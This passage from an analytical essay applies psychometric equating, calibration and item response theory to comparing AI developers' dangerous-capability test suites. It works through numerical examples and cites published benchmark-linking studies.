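- Both forms are equally reliable.
- The link is symmetric.
- The link is equitable, meaning that test takers have no reason to prefer one form to the other.
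- The link is population invariant.

Equity is the hardest requirement to check, because it has to hold at every level of ability. It also explains why equal reliability matters. Suppose a model's true ability is somewhat above a danger threshold. The model will probably score above the threshold on a reliable suite, but it has a better chance of scoring below it by luck on an unreliable one. A developer that wanted to avoid stronger safeguards would therefore prefer the unreliable suite, even after an analyst had aligned the two sets of scores.

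Moses adds a sixth requirement, that test takers work under the same conditions, including the instructions, timing, aids, scoring and how much the result matters to them. He also asks for reliability to be high as well as equal, since two forms that measured mostly luck could be equally reliable. Psychometricians treat the requirements as goals, and some have criticized them as vague or impossible to meet. Still, if a form clearly misses one, users have a reason not to treat its scores as interchangeable with another form's.

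### Checking population invariance

Population invariance is the easiest requirement to test with data. The analyst estimates the link once for the whole group and again for each subgroup, then compares the results. Dorans and Holland devised a measure for this, the root mean square difference, which von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, tried out with colleagues on five testing programmes:

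RMSD(x) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ(Y)

Here e(x) is the link for the whole group, eⱼ(x) is the link for subgroup j, and wⱼ is that subgroup's weight. The weights add up to 1. Dividing by σ(Y), the standard deviation on the old form, lets analysts compare the result across tests. To get one figure for the whole test, they average the squared differences over all the scores before taking the square root.

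Suppose that the link for all models converts 60 on one form to 61 on the other, while the link for developer A's models alone gives 58 and the link for all other models gives 64. If both subgroups have equal weight and σ(Y) is 10, each subgroup is three points from the overall link and the RMSD is 0.3. A common threshold is half a reported point, the smallest difference that rounding would not normally remove, which is an RMSD of 0.05 here. The link fails because its RMSD is six times that threshold. The RMSD also understates the practical problem, because the two subgroups' conversions are six points apart.

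The choice of weights also affects the result. Analysts often weight each subgroup by its size, which in AI would give the most influence to the developer that had released the most models. Some psychometricians argue for equal weights instead. But with only three or four models in each subgroup, much of the difference between the subgroups' links could be due to chance.

The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* shows how far a link can depend on the test taker. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) adjusted English and Korean cipher puzzles separately until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, had about the same success rate on both (51.0 per cent in English and 54.7 per cent in Korean). GPT-5.5 also did about equally well on both (95.3 and 93.7 per cent), but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3 per cent of the English puzzles and 5.7 per cent of the Korean ones. A link based on the reference model would have treated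 the two sets as nearly equal in difficulty, which would have been wrong by almost 70 percentage points for DeepSeek's model. Choi and colleagues did not intend the sets as parallel forms, since the Korean puzzles require the solver to take syllables apart and put them back together. But an analyst who had only the reference model's scores could easily have thought they were.

Invariance can also fail over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which presents a price index for AI services, reports that six of the nine benchmarks with enough data behaved differently for models from different years. One likely reason is that some models had trained on the questions. Moses reports that some of the worst errors in educational linking come from estimating a link in one group and then applying it to another. AI evaluators would be doing this with almost every new generation of models.

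### Why the construction of the tests matters most

The American army also had a test called Beta, for men who could not read and write English. Its statisticians gave Alpha and Beta to a special sample of soldiers and put both tests on one scale of seven grades. They put more work into this link than into linking the five forms of Alpha, whose scores they apparently never adjusted. Yet Holland does not count the link between Alpha and Beta as equating, because the two tests had different formats and questions. The forms of Alpha were much closer to interchangeable, simply because of how the army had built them.

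Kolen says that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty but not for differences in content. In one of his examples, group A answers 70 per cent of one type of question correctly and 80 per cent of another, and for group B the percentages are reversed. On a form with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75 per cent. On a form where three quarters of the questions are of the first type, group A averages 72.5 per cent and group B 77.5. A link from the balanced form to the other would have to subtract 2.5 points for group A and add 2.5 for group B, so no single conversion suits both groups, however large the sample. Kolen used these numbers to warn against unrepresentative anchors, but the same arithmetic applies to whole tests.

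The questions on a test can still measure different skills. Dorans, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, explained the results of an earlier simulation in which 80-question tests covered two subjects. When both tests had the same mix of subjects, the link was the same for three groups of students at different levels, even if skills in the two subjects were only weakly related. When the mix differed, the link changed from group to group, and it changed more when the skills were less closely related. A hacking suite could therefore test both finding software flaws and moving through a network, and an analyst could still equate its forms if each had the same mix.

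Developers A and B from the opening example did not work from a common blueprint, and their suites do badly against the requirements:

| Requirement | The suites of developers A and B |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Fails. Each developer chose its own mix of skills, and both would match only by accident. |
| Equal reliability | Fails. A has 50 exercises and B has 20. |
| Symmetry | Passes, if the analyst uses one of the three formulas above. |
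| Equity | Fails. A developer would have reason to prefer whichever suite favoured its model's strengths or left more to luck. |
| Population invariance | Probably fails, because the mix of skills differs. Nobody can check until several developers' models have taken both suites. |
| Same conditions (added by Moses) | Fails at present. A and B could agree on budgets, tools, attempts and safeguards. |

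Symmetry is the only requirement that the suites clearly meet, and they meet it because of the formula. Running both suites under the same conditions would help, and B could make its suite more reliable by writing more exercises, but the suites would still differ in content. An analyst can still link tests of unequal length, or apply the equating formulas to tests that measure different things, but the result is a weaker kind of link.

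### Parallel forms of AI tests

Equating is more plausible within a single suite, when one organization writes several forms to the same blueprint and runs them in the same way. Makers of public benchmarks already do something similar because test questions leak. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a test of Thai legal questions, cites GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public arithmetic benchmark. Several families of models did up to 13 per cent worse on the private version.

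NitiBench+ has a hidden test set, a published validation set and a reserve of 672 questions that would replace the test set if it leaked. All three cover the same 17 fields of law. The hidden and published sets are similarly difficult. Across 13 models, a model's two scores differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most on the benchmark's scale, and the rank correlations between the two sets were 0.97 to 0.99. This close match also helps reveal leaks, since a new model that does much better on the published set was probably trained on it.

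A high correlation alone would have been weaker evidence. *GreekMMLU* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 between models' average scores on its public and private questions. The two sets order models in much the same way, but the correlation would be just as high if every model scored ten points lower on the private questions. Equating the two sets would also require the mean and standard deviation of the scores on each.

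Software can generate new test forms for some kinds of task. Choi and colleagues tuned their puzzle generators so that the reference model would solve 75 per cent of easy puzzles, 50 per cent of medium ones and 25 per cent of hard ones, give or take ten percentage points. They then generated new puzzles for 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Twenty stayed within the intended range, and the other four missed it by at most seven points. The order from easy to hard stayed the same for every task. Choi and colleagues conclude that new puzzles keep this order but only approximately keep their absolute difficulty.

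Some of that variation is due to chance. With 100 puzzles and a success rate of 50 per cent, a score has a standard error of five points, and the difference between scores on two such sets has a standard error of about seven. If a developer replaced a 100-task suite with a fresh one, a model's score could therefore change by several points even if the generator worked properly. If the danger threshold was a score on the old suite, the developer would have to estimate how much the two suites differ in difficulty before applying the threshold to the new one.

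The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that at least two people solved every puzzle kept in these sets, but this does not ensure that the sets are equally hard for AI. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reported that one AI system solved 76.1 per cent of the public set and 72.9 per cent of the semi-private one. The gap is hard to interpret because the semi-private set has 120 puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), which gives a score near 73 per cent a standard error of about four points. A restriction on data retention also lowered the system's accuracy in the semi-private run, and Land advises caution in comparing the two scores.

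Larger gaps are common. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, found that scores fell by 10 to 20 per cent from public to private sets, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers reported both. The private puzzles may be harder, or developers may have tuned their systems to the public ones. If an analyst estimated the link with models that had already seen the public questions, their advantage would make the public set look easier than it is, and the formula would wrongly add points to private scores to compensate. An analyst can measure the difference in difficulty only with models that have seen neither set.

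Some hidden test sets are not parallel forms of the public set. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next version of the benchmark, explains that the public set deliberately omits some of the private set's game mechanics. This protects the private set, but it also means the two sets do not share a blueprint. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a more consistent approach, which uses the same procedure to build new private tests from each half-year's scientific papers. But the two later releases use fewer questions, which makes their scores less reliable.

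Skipping equating can cause large jumps in scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had changed its scale at least five times without changing its name. For models scored both before and after a change, the typical new score was between 56 and 88 per cent of the old one, so an unchanged model with 50 points might drop to between 28 and 44. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same systems on both the old and new versions of a revised benchmark, if possible on matched tasks. This is the single-group design from educational testing.

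### Equating a dangerous capability suite

A developer could apply the same method to a dangerous capability suite. It would write more tasks than it needed, sort them by skill and format, and divide each category at random between two forms. It would then run the same models on both forms, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts. Anthropic's capsid task might suit this well, because its 1,000 unpublished sequences could make two forms of 500. The long-form virology test has only two tasks, so it could not be split this way.

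The number of models would limit the precision of the adjustment. Suppose that twelve models score three points lower on average on the new form, and that the difference varies from model to model with a standard deviation of six points. If the models were unrelated, the standard error of the three-point adjustment would be 6/√12, or about 1.7 points. If they came from three closely related families and gave only as much information as three and a half unrelated models, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. That is larger than the adjustment itself, so the forms might not differ in difficulty at all. Kolen warns that equating error is sometimes so large that it is better not to equate. Here the developer might do better to leave the scores unadjusted and report the uncertainty.

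Errors also build up when a developer keeps replacing its forms. If the developer links each new form only to the previous one and the errors are independent, the standard error after four links is twice that of a single link. The SAT reduced this problem between 1994 and 2016 by linking each new form to four old ones, according to Moses. AI developers could do the same more cheaply if they kept their old forms secret and could still run their older models.

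To equate scores across developers, at least part of their testing would have to stop using separately built suites. An outside body could write one large set of tasks to a single blueprint, divide it into forms, and give each developer a different form, so that a leak at one company would not spoil the test for the others. The outside body would also have to run several companies' models on more than one form, because a link based on one developer's models might not hold for other developers' models.

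## Calibration: different tests of the same ability

Calibration can link two suites that differ in blueprint, length, difficulty and format, as long as they measure the same construct. An analyst relates each suite to a common scale, so that a model would get the same result from either suite on average over many repetitions. Equating also requires the scatter of results around that average to match, whereas after calibration one suite may still give much less precise results than the other.

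In an example from the US National Academies, testers use a short form of a test for screening and calibrate its scores to the long form. An AI developer might similarly run 20 tasks on every intermediate version of a model and 200 tasks before release. Holland notes that it usually makes sense to convert scores from the less reliable form to the scale of the more reliable one, but that converting them cannot make the short form more reliable.

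### The cricket thermometer

Crickets can illustrate the problem. They chirp faster in warm weather, so somebody who counts chirps can estimate a temperature that is right on average but much less exact than a thermometer's. If 10 per cent of a set of cities are truly below 70°F and 13 per cent are above 80°F, calibrated cricket readings might put 22 per cent below 70°F and 25 per cent above 80°F. Errors move some cities out of the middle range and others into it, but more move out because most cities are truly in the middle.

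If both sets of temperatures follow a bell curve, these percentages imply the same average for both, about 75.3 degrees. The standard deviation is about 4.2 degrees for the true temperatures and 6.9 for the cricket readings. Since the variances of independent quantities add, the crickets' error has a standard deviation of about 5.5 degrees.

An analyst who wanted the right number of hot cities could pull the cricket readings toward their overall average until their distribution matched the thermometer's. This would correct the two percentages, but it would also lower a warm region's average from 83 degrees to about 80. The regional average did not need correcting, because the errors of individual crickets largely cancel out over a whole region, so the adjustment removes some of the real difference between the region and the overall average.

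An official who wants to know how many AI models exceed a danger threshold has the same problem. Suppose the true abilities of 100 models have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 65. About seven models truly exceed it. A calibrated suite whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10 would put about 14 models above the threshold, but only about four of those would belong there. If the official reduced the scores' standard deviation to 10, about seven models would score above the threshold, which is the right number. But only about three of those would truly exceed it, so the official would miss four of the seven dangerous models, rather than three with the original scores.

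No single list of converted scores gives both the best estimate for each model and the right number of models above a threshold, so it is better to estimate that number separately. The observed scores have a variance of 200. If repeated testing shows that 100 of this is error, true ability has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which puts about seven models above 65, though the calculation doesn't identify which seven.

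### Four free throws or twenty

Free throws in basketball show how unequal accuracy can affect one test taker. Suppose players pass a test by making at least 75 per cent of their free throws, and one version has four throws while another has 20. A player who makes half of all throws in the long run can expect to score 50 per cent on either version, so the percentages from the two versions are already on a common scale.

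The player's chance of passing still differs greatly between the short and long versions. Four throws have 16 equally likely sequences of hits and misses, and five of them contain at least three hits, so the chance of passing is 5/16, or 31 per cent. In 20 throws the player needs at least 15 hits, which happens in 21,700 of 1,048,576 sequences, or about 2 per cent. A player who makes 90 per cent of throws in the long run is instead more likely to pass the long version (99 per cent) than the short one (95 per cent).

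AI developers usually hope their models will stay below the bar, so their preferences are the reverse of the players'. With the same bar, a developer whose model has a true success rate of 50 per cent should choose the long suite, and one whose model has a true success rate of 90 per cent should choose the short one. If a regulator let developers choose, the most dangerous models would tend to get the least accurate test.

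### Item response theory

Free throws are all equally hard, but hacking exercises are not, so a percentage also depends on which exercises a suite contains. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each task separately from the ability of each test taker. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a test taker solves a task is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

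Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If the model's ability is one unit higher, its chance is 82 per cent on a task with a discrimination of 1.5 but 62 per cent on a task with a discrimination of 0.5. Some textbooks multiply a by 1.7, which changes only the units. For multiple-choice questions, analysts often add a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. They can calibrate judges' ratings in a similar way, by estimating how severe each judge is.

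Once the difficulty and discrimination of every task are known, the analyst can estimate a model's ability from whichever tasks it attempted. The usual method is to find the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most probable. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) explains that if the formula fits the data and the estimates are good, an easy test and a hard one give the same ability, apart from measurement error.

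That error can be large. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly

SE(θ) = 1 / √( Σ a²P(1 − P) )

where the sum runs over all the tasks. Suppose that a suite has 20 tasks, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. For a model with an ability of 0, the standard error is 0.45. For a model with an ability of 3, it is 1.05, because the model solves nearly everything and each success adds little information. A second suite with 20 tasks of difficulty 3 would be the accurate one for the stronger model. The two suites could be perfectly calibrated and equally long, and an auditor would still have good reason to prefer one of them near a high danger threshold.

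A model that solves every task has no finite ability estimate, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable. Analysts can get one by combining the results with a prior assumption about how ability is distributed. Moses explains that such estimates are too low for test takers above the average and too high for those below it, so they spread less than true abilities do. Estimates without the assumption spread more, like the cricket readings. An auditor who compares ability estimates with a threshold therefore needs to know which method produced them.

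An analyst can also use the common scale to translate scores between suites. Adding up P(θ) over all the tasks in a suite gives the number that a model of ability θ is expected to solve. In one of Cook and Eignor's examples, an expected score of 45 on a new form corresponds to an ability of 1.59, which gives an expected score of 43.3 on the harder old form. An auditor could translate a threshold on B's suite into an expected score on A's suite in the same way. The translation can also cover scores that no model has reached yet. Cook and Eignor consider this an advantage at the top of the scale, where important decisions are often made. For scores beyond the data, though, the auditor would be relying on the formula alone.

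The translation is exact only for expected scores, but the auditor has actual scores, which include luck. Cook and Eignor report that testers apply it to actual scores anyway, with reasonable results but no theoretical justification. They also warn that no equating method works well for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, although many people believe item response theory does. Item response theory can put such tests on one scale if they measure the same ability, but it cannot make their scores interchangeable.

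### Joining two separately estimated scales

Developers A and B could each fit the formula to their own results, but they would get two different scales. The formula depends only on a(θ − b), so the data do not determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Software often sets the average ability in the group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.5 on B's scale then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the models B tested, so it is not comparable with 1.5 on A's scale.

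If the formula fits, the two scales differ only by a stretch, s, and a shift, t. Textbooks call these constants A and B, which would be confusing here. To move from B's scale to A's, the analyst changes abilities, difficulties and discriminations together:

θ* = sθ + t

b* = sb + t

a* = a / s

These changes don't affect any predicted success rate, because (a/s) × [(sθ + t) − (sb + t)] = a(θ − b). To find s and t, the analyst needs something that appears on both scales, such as a set of shared tasks. Suppose A and B both used the following five tasks and estimated their difficulties separately.

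| Shared task | Difficulty on B's scale | Difficulty on A's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The simplest method matches the means and standard deviations of the difficulties, as linear equating does with scores. The stretch is 0.85/0.71, or 1.2, and the shift is 0.2 − 1.2 × 1.0, or −1.0. B's average model is at 0 on B's scale, so it is at −1.0 on A's scale, one unit below A's average model.

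Suppose that B's newest model has an ability of 1.5 on B's scale, and A's newest model has an ability of 1.0 on A's scale. On A's scale, B's model has an ability of 1.2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.8, so A's model is the stronger one. The conversion doesn't affect predictions for individual tasks. If task 3 has a discrimination of 1.2 on B's scale, its discrimination on A's scale is 1.0, and either scale gives B's model a 65 per cent chance of solving it.

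Alternatively, the analyst can fit the formula to both developers' results at once. Each shared task then has a single difficulty, and all tasks and models are on one scale from the start. Without shared tasks or models, a joint analysis would still produce numbers for both suites, but nothing in the data would connect them.

The other option is to use shared test takers. If several models took both suites, the analyst can match the means and standard deviations of their abilities instead of the tasks' difficulties. Cook and Eignor say that testers usually prefer difficulties because those estimates are the most stable. That makes sense for a school test, where thousands of students answer each question. In AI evaluation, a model may attempt 50 tasks while only a dozen models attempt each task, so the ability estimates could well be more stable.

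Matching abilities will usually make the stretch too small when suite B is shorter than suite A. B's 20 exercises give noisier estimates than A's 50, so the shared models' estimated abilities spread too widely on B's scale. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the error variance before calculating the standard deviations.

### Whether the tasks measure one ability

The formula has a single θ for each model, so all the tasks must draw on one ability, or on the same mixture of abilities. Cook and Eignor point out that the item response methods they describe require this, though equating in general does not.

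Suppose that a model has an ability of 2 at finding software flaws and 0 at moving through a network. A's suite has 80 per cent flaw-finding tasks and 20 per cent network tasks, B's suite has the reverse, and every task has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. The model's estimated ability would be about 1.6 on A's suite and 0.4 on B's. Neither estimate is a mistake, and adding more tasks in the same proportions would not bring them together. If the danger threshold were 1, the model would be above it on A's suite and below it on B's.

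An analyst can look for this problem by estimating each model's ability twice, once from the flaw-finding tasks and once from the network tasks. If both sets of tasks measure the same ability, the two estimates should agree within their margins of error. The analyst can also check whether a formula with two abilities predicts held-out results better than a formula with one, much as Desai and colleagues did for pairs of public benchmarks. Both checks need models that differ in their relative strength at the two skills. If every model in the group were equally good at both, the tasks would seem to measure one ability, and the problem would appear only when somebody trained a more specialized model.

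Results on different tasks can also be related for reasons other than ability. If ten exercises use the same simulated network and a model fails to log in, it fails all ten. Treating these failures as ten separate pieces of evidence, as the formula does, makes the margin of error too small. Analysts can detect this problem by checking whether results on two tasks are still correlated after allowing for ability. Scoring the ten exercises as a single task would help.

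### Whether difficulty is the same for every kind of model

Two AI models of equal ability must also have the same chance of solving any given task, whichever developer built them. In the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula in which every task has the same discrimination, the order of difficulty is then the same for every AI model. In the two-parameter version, the order can differ between weak and strong AI models, because the curves of two tasks cross when one is steeper than the other, but it is still the same for equally able AI models from different developers.

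The analyst can check this with the shared tasks, by estimating their difficulties separately for A's models and B's models and plotting one set against the other. The points should lie close to a straight line, as they do in the table above. A task far from the line is unusually easy or hard for one developer's models. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and testers normally look for it before they use an anchor.

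One bad task can badly distort the conversion when the anchor is short. Suppose A's models had seen task 5 in training, so that its difficulty on A's scale came out as −0.6 instead of 1.4. The stretch would fall to 0.89 and the shift to −1.09, and the converted ability of B's newest model would drop from 0.8 to 0.25. If the analyst noticed the outlier and removed it, the other four tasks would give the original conversion.

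Removing tasks works when only a few do not fit. In Choi and colleagues' cipher puzzles, DeepSeek's model could solve most of the English set but almost none of the Korean one, so the analyst would have to drop one language altogether. Moses cautions that removing tasks because they do not fit can narrow the construct, and that removing test takers can narrow the population to which the scale applies. If an analyst cut every task that favoured one developer, the remaining suite might fit the formula well but no longer cover the skills that made the capability dangerous.

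The plot also cannot show a problem that affects all the shared tasks equally. If A's models had trained on the whole anchor, every shared task would be easier for them by a similar amount. The points would still form a straight line, and the analyst would conclude that A's models were more capable. Somebody would have to test both developers' models on tasks that neither had seen to discover the leak.

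### Whether there are enough results

Cook and Eignor report that testers who applied the three-parameter model to the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 test takers per question and had accepted as few as 1,800 to 2,000. Simpler models need fewer test takers.

Difficulty estimates are less precise when few test takers attempt a task. If a task has a discrimination of 1 and the test takers' abilities are known and all close to its difficulty, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 2/√N. This is 0.04 with 2,500 test takers and 0.58 with 12. If A and B each tested a dozen models, the difference between their two estimates for one shared task would have a standard error of about 0.8. The leaked task in the last example, which was two units out of place, would probably be noticed, but a task one unit out of place might not be.

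Averaging over more shared tasks makes the shift more precise. With 20 of them, its standard error would be about 0.18 in this best case. Cook and Eignor recommend an anchor at least 20 per cent as long as the test, and Moses gives the long-standing rule as at least 20 questions or 20 per cent. Twenty per cent would be ten tasks for A's suite of 50, but only four for B's suite of 20. Four are too few to protect the conversion from one bad task, so A and B would do better to share 20 tasks, even if this doubled the length of B's suite.

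Repeated attempts are only a partial substitute for more models. If each of the 12 models tried a task eight times, the 96 results would reduce the standard error to about 0.2, but only for the task's difficulty for those 12 models. If the task is unusually easy for one model because of how its developer trained it, it will be unusually easy in all eight attempts. To see how much the link depends on particular models, an analyst can remove one family of related models at a time and estimate the scale again. If the stretch, the shift or the order of the models near the threshold changes substantially, there are too few data to support a conclusion about any one model.

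The Rasch model has advantages when there are so few AI models. It has one parameter per task instead of two, and joining two Rasch scales requires only shifting one of them by a constant. But Moses notes that Rasch models are less likely to fit real results. If some tasks separate strong AI models from weak ones much better than others do, the Rasch model's estimates will be more stable but systematically wrong.

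### What developers A and B would have to share

The overall scores, 62 per cent and 30 per cent, cannot be used for calibration. An analyst needs the results for individual tasks and enough information to check the conditions above.

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Success or failure on every attempt, by task and by model | Estimating difficulties and abilities, and finding tasks that do not fit |
| Results on about 20 shared tasks, or on both suites for a group of shared models | Connecting the two scales |
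| Tools, budgets, safeguards and scoring rules for each run | Confirming that a shared task was equally hard for both sets of models |
| The family and version of each model | Judging how much independent information the group provides |
| Any training on the tasks or close copies of them | Removing leaked tasks |
| The skill that each task is meant to test | Checking for more than one ability |

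Neither developer would have to publish its private tasks, because the analyst can identify each task by a code number and estimate its difficulty without seeing its text. But the statistics alone are not enough to judge whether both suites test the same ability and whether the shared tasks represent it well, so somebody has to read the tasks. An outside body could do this under a confidentiality agreement, as McCaslin and colleagues proposed for other sensitive details.

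Shared models would require even less exchange between competitors. An outside tester could run openly available models on both suites, and A and B would never see each other's tasks or newest models. But the best open models are some months behind the leading ones. The link between the two scales would be most accurate at the open models' level of ability, and the analyst would have to assume that the same conversion held at the higher levels where the danger thresholds are.

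## Attempts to put AI models on one calibrated scale

Researchers have used formulas like these to place hundreds of AI models on common scales. Most of the data come from public benchmarks of general ability or everyday safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. None of the main attempts links developers' private test suites for dangerous capabilities, but these attempts do show how calibration works when the test takers are AI models, and how the same formula can produce a weaker kind of link.

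### A scale built from average scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public ranking of models by the research organization Epoch AI. They had 1,324 average scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To ensure that the benchmarks overlapped, they kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

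The method applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. To fix the zero point and the unit, they gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

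On average, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Comparison with outside data is more informative, because the formula was fitted to those same scores. METR, an organization that tests how much AI models can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a human. Ability on the common scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

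The errors followed a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. One is roughly general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

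Because the method uses average scores, its results also depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. Suppose a model's coding score implies an ability of 1 and its vision score implies an ability of 3. If both benchmarks count equally, the estimate is about 2. If the coding benchmark's owner then splits it at random into two halves, the model has three scores, which imply abilities of 1, 1 and 3, and the estimate falls to about 1.7 even though the model's answers haven't changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead. A random split would then make no difference, but a benchmark with 16,000 questions would outweigh one with 200, so the analyst would still have to decide how much each skill should count.

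Some of the 1,324 scores also come from outside testers who used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites an analysis in which the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 30 percentage points. A fit like this one counts the gain from a better scaffold as higher model ability.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids part of this problem by running the tests itself. For its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it fitted a similar scale to benchmarks from five domains and concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. On CAISI's scale, 200 more points triple the odds of solving a given task, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to 75 per cent. This holds for every task only if all models have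 the same relative strengths. In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI reported cyber capabilities separately from overall capabilities, which is more useful to people concerned with a threshold for cyberattacks.

### Two scales described as equating

Many public benchmarks resemble one another, and splitting one benchmark in two is an extreme case of this problem. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering about 10 per cent of the possible combinations. They fitted one rising curve per benchmark, which they call "score equating", and gave less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resembled those of others.

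To test the weighting, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of one benchmark and fitted the scale again, repeating this for eight different benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when all benchmarks had equal weight, and by 0.63 places with the new weights, although one model still moved by 44. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies, the new weights made the ranking slightly less stable than equal weights did. They corrected this by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks its developer had reported.

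*The Price of Intelligence* uses "fixed-parameter equating" to connect older and newer benchmarks. Its author, Louis Zhu, needed a measure of quality for a price index of AI services, and fitted one to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Zhu first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of ten anchor benchmarks, which had results from both before and after July 2024, then held those values fixed while estimating everything else. This keeps a new benchmark with few results from distorting the whole scale, but any fault in the anchors affects every other estimate.

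Removing the six anchors that behaved differently for models from different years left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to alter the price index a great deal. When Zhu treated the ability estimates as exact, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 59 per cent a year with all ten anchors and by about 32 per cent without those six. A regulator could use either version of the scale to tell which of two models is stronger, but would get different answers from the two about how far a model is from a threshold, or how soon the next model will reach it.

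Neither scale is the result of equating in the sense used here. Textbooks apply the word to item response methods, as Cook and Eignor did in their title, but the converted scores are interchangeable only if the tests meet the requirements for equating. Lin and Lin's benchmarks cover different abilities, and developers ran them under different conditions. Lin and Lin note that differences in questions, metrics and settings remain after the step they call equating. The equity requirement is not met either, because developers chose which scores to report and could leave out those that made their models look weak. Zhu's anchors cover different subjects, and they are not population invariant if the year of release matters as much as it seems to. Zhu's procedure is a standard way to carry out a calibration, but whether the result counts as one depends on the benchmarks.

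### Scales built from individual questions

Analysts can check much more when they have results for each question. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used answers to five benchmarks from more than 3,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Fitting all the questions at once would have taken too much computing, so Li and colleagues divided them into subsets of at least 100 and calibrated each subset separately. Every model had answered every question, so they could link the subsets through these shared models by matching means and standard deviations.

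The formula fitted acceptably on all five benchmarks by the usual standards. It also let Li and colleagues choose the most informative questions for each model as the test went on. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 questions, about 41 were enough to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157 units. Li and colleagues had first removed questions that almost every model answered correctly and questions that had little correlation with the total score. This helps the formula fit, but it may also discard questions that measure something different from the rest.

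When Li and colleagues ranked the models by estimated ability instead of the share of correct answers, between 23 and 31 per cent of them moved by more than ten places. Ten places is not a large move among 3,000 models, but the change raises the question of which ranking to believe. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 1.5 and half with 0.5. Model X solves eight of the more discriminating tasks and two of the others, and model Y does the reverse. Both score 50 per cent, but X's estimated ability is 0.5 and Y's is −0.5.

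Li and colleagues regard such distinctions as an advantage of the method. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that the formula has changed what "capability" means, and that readers may not notice. The warning seems especially important for dangerous capabilities. A task's discrimination depends on how closely success on it correlates with success on the other tasks among the models in the linking group. If only a few specialized models could carry out a crucial step in making a pathogen, and they were mediocre at everything else, the formula would give that step a low discrimination and therefore little weight.

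Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested whether a single ability could explain the results of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and chose one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. This structure still left correlations between individual questions unexplained, so the usual margins of error are too small. They also found that progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another. Many of the models were altered versions of the same few base models, so they provide only as much information as far fewer unrelated models would.

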